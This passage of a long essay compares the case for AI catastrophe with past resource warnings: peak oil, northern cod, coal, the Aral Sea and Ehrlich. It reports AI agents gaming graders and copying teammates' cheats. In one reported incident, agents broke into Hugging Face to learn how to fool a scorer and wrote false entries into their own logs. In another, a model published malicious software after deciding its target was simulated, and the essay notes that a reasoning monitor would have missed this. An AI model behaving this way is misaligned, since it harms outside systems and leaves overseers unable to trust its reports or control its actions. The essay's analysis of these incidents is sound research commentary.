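The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took copies of the o3 model saved early and late in its reinforcement learning, without any safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. One version learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders value honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that aims to do what its developers want should follow the leaders' preference, regardless of what the grader rewards.

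The late copy broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early copy's figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The same tendency appeared in trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later copies sided with the grader over users or developers more often, but their choices between two other authorities hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that later copies had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

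The late copy broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The experiment therefore showed that the model became honest when it expected honesty to score well, not that an honest model became dishonest. The copies lacked the safety training that developers normally add, so the figures do not describe a released product.

The result may not apply to every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a participant in a training course, repeated the method on the open model Olmo 3. It compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. The study was much smaller, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. The amount and variety of training may matter.

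### Why unrewarded habits spread

Several groups have tried to explain why training would strengthen a habit that nobody rewards. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and reasons about its grader in 40 of them. Of those 40 attempts, 30 pass, and so do 30 of the other 60. If training makes the model resemble its 60 successful attempts, half its attempts will now involve reasoning about the grader, up from 40%. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same answer:

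change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Here the covariance is 0.30 − (0.40 × 0.60) = 0.06, and dividing by the average reward of 0.60 gives a rise of ten percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to a simple simulated learner. Traits became more common when they happened to accompany good actions and less common when they accompanied bad ones, although the reward never depended on the traits.

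*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used a related formula, in which how strongly training reinforces a behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is and how much better than average it scores. The model's developers fitted one constant on a single training run, then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. The predictions and results had a correlation of 0.79. The developers used the predictions to remove unwanted habits such as needless formatting.

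In December, Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave the most general treatment in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework separately measures the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis from a toy model. A trick that suits one kind of task is reinforced only by that task, while guessing what the grader will reward helps with all of them. If this is right, the varied training that makes models more useful also makes reward-seeking more likely.

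These equations are the AI argument's closest equivalent to Hubbert's records of oil found per foot drilled, because they turn a dispute about what training does into numbers that researchers can check. They work only for traits that someone has thought to measure, and a hidden aim is harder to measure than excess formatting.

### Cheating that passes between agents

Developers now run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in large teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads within such teams, using about 20,000 agents in 17 experiments. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade, instead of submitting correct code or reporting the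 fault. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| In a network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheating | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheating | 44% |

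Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating also began without one. In teams whose record was still empty, a third of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 with an empty record and no such sentence.

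An agent could reasonably read the sentence as a hint that only the tests mattered, so the experiments are weak evidence of a settled aim to cheat. They are better evidence that agents become much less likely to follow a plain rule once they see that breaking it works. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, against 32% for those that had not. The effect shrank when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, where the figures were 39% and 32%.

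Honest agents could also limit the cheating. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

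### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 involved a much larger group of agents, which no experimenter had put together. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

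The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to work out why they had broken into a real company's systems. Most agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce passing answers to impossible tasks, but reasoned that the scorer might detect how they had done it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place.

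This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents gathered information, allies and access to other people's computers to pass a test. It also partly answers Thorstad's complaint that the known examples came from very simple agents. But seeking reward for themselves does not explain everything the agents did, because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

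The agents also studied how to falsify their own logs. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all small and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary under the same title that the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded earlier trouble during training, so the report can describe the motives but not how training produced them. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how training leads to them. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI timelines had underestimated how quickly its inputs would change,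 wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

### Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models broke into real systems. In each, the evaluators had told the model that its target was fictional and that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In July the company said the incidents it then knew of were closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning kept describing a simulation. By September it thought that biased reasoning and recklessness in the models had contributed. Biased reasoning here means reading evidence in whatever way lets the model continue, and recklessness means being willing to cause harm to finish the task.

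In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. At one point it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be unacceptable, then decided that the internet was probably simulated. Thorstad had found it reassuring that a language model could explain why a harmful act was wrong, but Mythos 5 could also do this and still published the software.

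When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but behaved much the same. Telling it outright that the target was on the public internet did stop it from publishing. Reminding it which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier.

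Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. They behaved more like an employee who knows the rules but keeps finding reasons to make exceptions than like the power-seeking systems Carlsmith describes.

How often such behaviour occurs depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's July account covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents it reported. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. But when Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate across all runs was low mostly because few of them gave a model the opportunity.

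### The case for reassurance

Evan Hubinger, who studies alignment at Anthropic, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), though he remained very worried about later ones. Some trends since then are encouraging. In the rebuilt Mythos 5 scenario, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took the harmful action about 30% of the time instead of 80%, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

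Ordinary precautions would also have prevented much of the damage. The site that hosted the malicious software removed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the evaluators had cut off internet access as intended. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, treats both companies' cases as failures of containment that established security practice can address. Monitoring alone may not be enough. One of Anthropic's tests found that a monitor reading the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

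Sceptics also argue that tests provoke the behaviour they report. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment*, complained that many of the most alarming results need "dirty or dissonant setups" unlike normal use. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* similarly argued that the incidents would not have happened if nobody had told the models to hack something. This is a good reason not to treat an 80% rate as typical, and Anthropic itself thinks such behaviour is unlikely in everyday use.

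The objection is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is possible. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. The forum discussion took its title from Apollo's finding on Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of that model was involved in one of Anthropic's four incidents, which its evaluators had not planned.

Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised the experiment as a test and sided with users because they thought graders would reward it. In Anthropic's replicas, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their lower rate of harmful behaviour might reflect better aims or a better ability to recognise when they are being watched.

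### From small failures to a large one

When geologists doubted an estimate of American oil, companies could drill more wells in the same country. Hubbert's sample still misled him about shale, but it came from the resource he was trying to estimate. AI researchers can test today's models as often as they like, but the argument for catastrophe is about systems that do not exist yet. Apollo Research gave this as a reason for moving its work from testing models to studying how training shapes them, writing in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

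The available trends do not settle the matter. Reward-seeking rose during o3's training, while biased reasoning has generally fallen across Anthropic's released models. Extending either trend to systems far more capable than people would repeat the mistake of the forecasters who fitted a single curve to Illinois oil production.

When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, the case for unintended aims rested mainly on evolution and on toy agents that put buckets on their heads. Since then, researchers have found capable language models that pursue a score against their developers' wishes, and agents have broken into real companies to get a test result. It is now hard to maintain that training reliably produces the intended behaviour, or that a system will follow a rule because it can state the rule. These findings make Carlsmith's third premise, that systems which seek power in unintended ways are much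 easier to build than safe ones, more plausible. They do not establish it, because Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that developers can train much of this behaviour away.

His later premises remain almost untested. The damage so far is far below the trillion dollars he had in mind, and the agents pursued narrow tasks that ended with their runs. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how chasing good scores might lead to human disempowerment, but calls its analysis "inherently speculative". A direct test would need a system capable of defeating the people running it.

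## Resource warnings that proved right

Peak oil is only one case, so we cannot tell from it alone which features of the argument made it fail. Other people have warned of trouble with a fishery, a coalfield, a lake or the world's food supply, and some of them were right. Comparing their warnings with peak oil is a harder test of the five questions.

### Northern cod

Fishermen took about 250,000 tonnes of cod a year from the waters off Newfoundland and Labrador for roughly a century before 1950, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament. Foreign trawlers pushed the catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, but by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. An international commission set quotas for part of that time, but it overestimated the stock and set them too high, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

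Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and expected the cod to recover. In 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The quota for all fleets rose only to 266,000 tonnes and stayed there until 1988.

Government scientists wanted the fleets to take about 18% of the fishable stock each year, so the right quota depended on the size of the stock. If the true stock was half the estimate, a quota meant to take 18% would take 36%. The scientists tracked the stock using research ships, which trawled the area every autumn, and reports from commercial trawlers of how much they caught for a given amount of fishing. The commercial figures can mislead, because crews go where the fish are. If half the cod disappear and the rest gather in half the area, a trawler that follows them catches as much per hour as before.

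Between 1983 and 1986, commercial catch rates rose while the surveys showed a decline, and the assessors assumed that the truth lay somewhere in between. *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?*, by Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, describes the objections of George Winters, who ran a research division in the fisheries department's Newfoundland branch. He argued that the department had overestimated the stock since 1977 because it relied too much on trawlers' catch rates. Colleagues blamed cold water for falling inshore catches, but Winters showed that these had fallen as the offshore fleet took a larger share of the stock.

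Biologists at Memorial University of Newfoundland reached the same conclusion in a review for an association of inshore fishermen. The department dismissed it as pseudoscience written for a political purpose. That year, though, its own advisory committee accepted that quotas consistent with the target would have been 30–70% lower than those it had recommended. The committee called the uncertainty normal for cod. Then the autumn survey of 1986 found an extraordinary number of fish. No cod stock could have grown so much in a year, but the assessors used the figure, which brought the survey results into line with the trawler data.

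In 1989 better models and a longer run of data showed that the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to meet the target. The minister set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. In March 1990 an independent panel under Leslie Harris urged an immediate cut, and the minister refused because of the hardship it would cause. The scientific committee was also at fault, because later that year it advised that there was no need to come down to the target in 1991.

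By 1992 the spawning stock of northern cod off Newfoundland, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, was between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes. It had been about 400,000 four years earlier and 1.6 million in the early 1960s. On 2 July the Canadian government closed the fishery, putting about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers out of work.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, found no drop in the number of young cod joining the stock, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a drop of 20%. That points to fishing, but the early 1990s were also the coldest period in seven decades, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, questions whether the trawler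 figures were to blame, since the data do not support every lesson people have drawn from the episode. The dissenters were right that there were fewer cod than the department thought, whatever caused most of the later decline.

The government expected the closure to last two years. A graph in its press release showed the spawning stock growing more than sixfold by 1994, to as much as 600,000 tonnes. Hutchings and colleagues point out that this required growth of 126–200% a year, while published estimates for northern cod were 9–19%. At those rates a sixfold increase takes 10 to 21 years. The actual increase took even longer, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, 34 years after the closure.

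Canada reopened the commercial northern cod fishery in 2024 and now classes the stock as healthy. In June the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a quota of 59,000 tonnes, less than a quarter of the mid-1980s quota. Critics say the healthy classification owes more to a changed definition than to growth in the stock. According to Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026), scientists regarded the same amount of cod as critically depleted a few years ago.

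The two sides disagree even about the old threshold for critical depletion. *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, an Oceana factsheet, puts it at about 790,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) puts it roughly 40% above the new one, which implies less than 400,000 tonnes. Today's stock is below the first figure and above the second. The department's figures show real growth since 2024, but they are unstable. It estimated the 2022 stock at 462,000 tonnes in one assessment and at 284,000 two years later. The department acknowledges in its latest assessment that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish justifies.

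Newfoundland suffered badly but did not collapse. The province lost about a tenth of its population in the 1990s, but crab and shrimp became more plentiful and supported a new fishery.

### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain could not keep growing on coal. Geologists thought the country had about 83 billion tons within reach. At the rate of the early 1860s, about 84 million tons a year, that would last a thousand years. But consumption was growing by 3.5% a year, and if that growth continued, the coal would last only about a century. Hubbert made the same point about American oil ninety years later.

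Jevons called Britain's coal mines "literally inexhaustible" but expected coal to become expensive as miners dug deeper, until countries with cheaper coal overtook Britain. He wrote in his second edition that by "the end" he meant the end of Britain's progress, "not the end or overturn of the nation".

Jevons argued that more efficient engines would not help, because cheaper steam power would find new uses and raise the total amount of coal burned. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox, and it is a reason to doubt that efficiency gains will correct a shortage. According to the 2012 blog post *The Coal Question*, from Points of Inflection, he also considered wind, water and solar power as replacements and still concluded that "We cannot long continue our present rate of progress."

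British coal output peaked in 1913, at 292 million tonnes according to Our World in Data or 287 million according to FRED's *Coal Production for United Kingdom*. Points of Inflection judges Jevons clearly right about production, and he was right on that narrow claim. Growth had slowed well before the peak. Growth of 3.5% a year would have required about 470 million tons in 1911, but Britain produced 272 million. Two royal commissions treated Jevons's high figures as a failed prediction, although he had calculated them to show that such growth was impossible. The United States, with cheaper coal, passed Britain's output around 1899.

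The decline after the peak fits Jevons's reasoning less well. The Guardian's *Declining industry* (2015) lists strikes, the switch to diesel and electric trains in the 1960s, cheap imports and the move to gas-fired power stations in the 1990s. Imports have exceeded home output since 2001 because foreign coal was cheaper to dig, as Jevons's reasoning would suggest. But most of the decline came from falling demand for coal, whatever its source. Factories, railways and households gave it up until power stations used around 80% of the supply, according to the UK government, and then the power stations gave it up too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026) puts 2025 output at 120,000 tonnes and attributes the contraction to reduced demand.

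Jevons was right that growth in coal output would end, but wrong that national progress would end with it. British income per person is now more than four times what it was in 1913, and most of the coal his geologists counted is still in the ground. Oil, which he underrated, and the substitutes he had dismissed allowed that progress to continue.

### A bell curve without depletion

Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal that burns with little smoke, shows how a peak forecaster can be right for the wrong reason. Homes in the north-eastern United States once relied on it for heating. Output rose through the nineteenth century, peaked at about 100 million tons in 1917, and then fell in a near mirror image of its rise. A forecaster who plotted the later figures by Hubbert's method would have found that they fit a straight line well, and could have used that line to estimate a total close to what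 miners eventually extracted.

That total doesn't measure how much anthracite there was, because the fall in output that Deming cites against Hubbert came from falling demand. Households switched to oil and gas, partly because long strikes in the 1920s had made anthracite supplies unreliable. Roughly 7 billion tons remain underground, more than miners ever took out, though only a fraction would be worth mining today. The logistic equation still fits because sales of a product that people adopt and then abandon can rise and fall as smoothly as output from a reservoir that empties. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a good fit whether output is falling because of a shortage, which would hurt consumers too, or because of falling demand, which would hurt only the miners.

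### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was the world's fourth-largest lake in 1960. It has no outlet. Two rivers brought it about 56 cubic kilometres of water a year, and evaporation removed about as much from a surface of some 67,000 square kilometres, which works out at a layer roughly 0.84 metres deep. A lake like this shrinks until its surface is small enough for evaporation to match the inflow:

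area = yearly inflow ÷ net yearly evaporation depth

When Soviet planners diverted the rivers feeding the Aral Sea to grow cotton, the result was easy to calculate. An inflow of 10 cubic kilometres would support a lake of about 12,000 square kilometres, less than a fifth of the sea's original area.

In 1988 the American geographer Philip Micklin reported in *Science* that the Aral Sea's level had dropped nearly 13 metres since 1960 and its area had shrunk by 40%. He warned that the sea could dwindle to a few salty remnants. By the 2010s less than a tenth of its surface was left. The fishery, which had landed over 40,000 tonnes a year, had closed by the early 1980s, and wind carried salt and pesticide residue from the exposed seabed over nearby farms and towns.

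Soviet planners expected the Aral Sea to shrink, but they thought the cotton grown with the diverted water was worth more. The people who lost their fishery and breathed the dust had no say in the decision, and farms did not pay for the water they took. The damage was partly reversible where someone had a reason to act. In 2005 Kazakhstan finished a dam that kept one river's water in the small northern part of the lake. Within about a year, the water level there rose by about 3 metres and fish began to return.

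### Ehrlich's famines and the bet on metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere did kill people that decade, but a few million rather than hundreds of millions. Food per person has risen almost steadily since. Deming attributes this to better seeds, fertiliser, pesticides and machinery. American maize yields stayed at about 25 bushels an acre until the 1930s and reached 177 in 2021.

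Ehrlich had measured population growth correctly, but he assumed that harvests could not keep up, although evidence against this was already appearing. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. The world population growth rate had also peaked, at about 2.2% a year in the early 1960s, before his book came out.

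In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. The $1,000 basket lost more than half its value, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

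Timing helped Simon win. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economist Katherine Kiel and two colleagues later ran the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. Simon's win is therefore weak evidence that metals always get cheaper. A win for Ehrlich would not have given his warnings much support either, since copper can double in price without anyone going hungry. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature. Simon declined, arguing that the trends did not measure human welfare directly.

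### The cases against the five questions

| Case | Decisive quantity | Corrected in time? | Intermediate predictions | Did the feared harm follow? | Open to refutation, and revised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World peak oil | URR, mostly assumed | Yes, after about six years of rising prices | Mostly true | No | Dates given, then moved |
| Northern cod, 1986 dissenters | Stock size, measured by surveys | No | True | Yes, for the fishery | Yes, and no revision needed |
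| Jevons on coal | Growth measured, cost of future coal assumed | Yes, by oil, gas and imports | True | No | No date given |
| Pennsylvania anthracite, as a bell curve | Total read off the curve | Buyers had already left | True | No | Fit could not reveal the error |
| Aral Sea | Inflow and evaporation, measured | No, except in the north | True | Yes | Yes, and no revision needed |
| Ehrlich on famine | Future harvests, assumed | Yes | Partly true | No | Dates given, conclusion kept |
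| Ehrlich on metals | Future supply, assumed | Yes | False | No | Yes, and he paid |

Intermediate predictions do little to distinguish the warnings that proved right from those that proved wrong. They came true for peak oil and for Jevons's warning about coal, as well as for the warnings about cod. Warnings that others can check are more honest and easier to learn from, but they are no more likely to be true. Ehrlich named a decade for his famines and bet money that metal prices would rise, and he was wrong both times.

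People who warned about cod and the Aral Sea correctly predicted that a particular fishery or lake would fail. Neither case supports the claim that losing a resource makes a society collapse, since both regions stayed inhabited and governed. The least accurate warnings tied the fate of a whole country, or of humanity, to one resource.

Resource warnings do better when they rest on measurements of the resource itself. The people who were right about cod and the Aral Sea had measured the thing that was disappearing, while Ehrlich measured how fast demand was growing and assumed a limit on supply. Even so, Hubbert measured how much oil drillers found per foot and still missed shale.

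The clearest difference between the warnings that proved right and those that proved wrong is whether people had an incentive to fix the problem. People could profit by relieving shortages of oil and food, but nobody owned the cod, and the cotton farms lost nothing when the lake dried up. Commercial catch rates in the cod fishery were also a misleading signal. They stayed high while the stock shrank, and the Harris panel warned that better boats and equipment were hiding how hard the fleet was fishing.

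People can judge only afterwards whether a problem was "corrected in time". In advance, they can check whether those who cause a loss also bear it and can see it coming, but even that is not decisive. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in aerosol cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, which has no owner and no price. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. The warning was right, and the worst harm did not happen because people believed it. If warnings were scored by whether disaster followed, this one would count as a failure.

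The argument for AI catastrophe does not match any row of the table. Its decisive quantity is a judgement, as in the failed warnings. As with cod, it is unclear whether feedback would correct the problem, partly because tests that models recognise can mislead, as the trawlers' catch rates did. Every threat in the table whose decisive quantity was assumed set off a correction, so these cases cannot show what to expect when a threat is both unmeasured and uncorrected.

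### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases, chosen because they are famous or instructive, are too few to establish a rule. Without anthracite, where nobody predicted a disaster, six warnings remain. If coin tosses decided the answers to the five questions, the chance that at least one question would perfectly separate the right warnings from the wrong ones would be about 15%. The real chance is higher, because a judge who knows the outcomes is tempted to score borderline answers to fit them. Jevons's warning, for example, could count as right or wrong, depending on whether the judge looks at coal or at Britain.

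A larger collection of cases comes from environmental and health regulation. For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who study the regulation of chemicals and other hazards, examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They agreed that four were false alarms: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In most of the others, the risk was real, the science was unsettled, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

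The review is good evidence that critics use the phrase "false alarm" carelessly, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The reviewers took their cases from critics' lists, not from a full record of warnings, and counted an alarm as false only if a regulator had acted on it and later evidence had shown the suspected hazard to be harmless. By that standard, Ehrlich's famine forecast would probably not count as a false alarm, because no regulator acted on it, and neither would most peak oil forecasts. The reviewers also counted unsettled cases in the warners' favour, though some may yet turn out to be harmless. Estimating the rate fairly would require a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

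## Who gave the warnings and who believed them

Critics have long pointed out that Hubbert, the founder of peak oil theory, had unusual politics. In 1933 he helped start Technocracy Incorporated, an American movement that wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. He wrote much of its study course, which argued that industrial growth could not last. More than twenty years before he published his forecast for American oil, he therefore had a political reason to expect growth to end. He was still right that American oil production would peak around 1970, and his politics were not the reason his estimate left out some oil.

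Jimmy Carter warned about oil to get an energy programme through Congress. In a televised speech on 18 April 1977 he told Americans that oil and gas were running out and called the effort to save energy the "moral equivalent of war". If consumption kept growing by 5% a year, he said, the world could use up all its proven reserves by the end of the 1980s. This was wrong even on his own assumptions. With 5% annual growth from the 60 million barrels a day he cited, the world would have burned a little under 400 billion barrels by then, and proven reserves were about 650 billion. Consumption then barely grew, and by 1989 stated reserves had risen to about a trillion barrels, partly through the OPEC revisions that Campbell distrusted.

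The movement that formed around 2000 had more technical knowledge. Campbell had spent decades exploring for oil companies, and his association held its first conference in Sweden in 2002. Simmons ran an investment bank whose clients drilled and serviced wells. The Oil Drum, a website that a political scientist and a mining engineer started in 2005, published detailed analyses by volunteers, who faced arguments from readers in the comments. When Saudi output fell by 8% in 2006, Stuart Staniford, one of the site's main writers, concluded that the country's oil fields were in decline. By 2012 Saudi Arabia was pumping more than it had before the fall. The site's editors stopped publishing in 2013 because they were receiving too few good new articles.

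### The believers

The best study of the movement's followers is *National Decline as the End of the World* (2013), by Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a scholar of American culture. He estimated that between 2005 and 2010 more than 200,000 Americans came to believe that scarcity would soon bring down industrial society. More than 1,500 people answered his surveys. According to a review on Resilience, he also interviewed believers and attended the association's 2009 conference in Denver.

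Most of the respondents in Schneider-Mayerson's *Peak Oil* (2015) were well educated and left-wing, the kind of people one might expect to join campaigns, but they mostly prepared on their own, for instance by storing food, learning practical skills or moving house. He attributes this partly to the spread of libertarian ideas, which had led even people on the left to expect little from government. The respondents came largely from peak oil websites, so they were probably more committed than the average person who worried about oil.

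Conservatives worried about oil prices too. Medical Xpress (2011) described a survey of the American public in which 69% thought a sharp rise in oil prices would harm people's health. Strong conservatives were the most worried, and 53% of them expected it to be very harmful. People can fear high oil prices, though, without believing that world oil output has peaked.

### Who changed their minds

John Michael Greer, a writer who began blogging about peak oil in 2006, has given two accounts of why the movement failed. In 2016 he mostly blamed the movement itself. He said its members had assumed that geology would set the pace of decline, although prices had as much influence. They had also expected shortages to force governments to listen, and had no plan in case that didn't happen.

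Ecosophia's later essay *The Fall and Rise of Peak Oil* puts more weight on money. Donors had paid for the conferences, and the essay says they moved on to climate change and let it be known that anyone who wanted funding should stop talking about oil. It concludes that people ignored its version of the theory and that events did not disprove it. It offers no evidence about the donors' reasons, and American output began to rise at about the same time.

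Greer deserves some credit for rejecting sudden collapse from early on and expecting each oil crisis to set off a partly successful search for new fuel. He also admits that he wrongly expected the next energy crisis in about 2022, and he attributes the error to the pandemic. He then guessed that one might come before 2030 and almost certainly would before 2035. The Hormuz crisis came in 2026, but a war caused it.

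His argument now depends on EROI, the ratio of energy produced to energy spent producing it, which pessimists had also cited against shale. By his figures, EROI has fallen from about 300 a century ago to between 10 and 40 today, so the share of energy left for other uses has dropped by less than ten percentage points. Such a small loss over a century does not explain well the decline in American working-class life that he partly blames on it.

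Some believers in peak oil changed their minds. The British columnist George Monbiot, who had warned about it for years, wrote in the Guardian in July 2012 that he had been wrong. A Harvard study by the oil executive Leonardo Maugeri had persuaded him that world production capacity could reach 110 million barrels a day by 2020. That figure was too high, since output was about 100 million in 2019, but Monbiot was right to drop the claim that supply was about to fall. He remained just as worried about oil, because he now thought there was enough of it to wreck the climate.

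### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the most cited survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median answer | Share who gave at least 10% |
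|---|---|---|---|
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any means, though one cause can't be more likely than all the causes together. Wording mattered even more for dates. Researchers put an even chance of AI outperforming people at every task 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Answers that change this much with the wording can't be precise measurements.

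Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey leaned towards alarm, and two funders known for their concern about AI risk paid for it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that much of the money went to paying respondents, so that people without strong views would also answer. Her best evidence is that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. The result is therefore unlikely to come from worried people volunteering more often, but it also suggests that many respondents gave a number they had hardly thought about.

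Relying on volunteers is a risk in other samples too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began. The question was slightly different, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers in mid-2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, or about 8% at most if alignment, control and disempowerment are included. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance can still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.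 Their survey also had a lower response rate, since they invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 answers.

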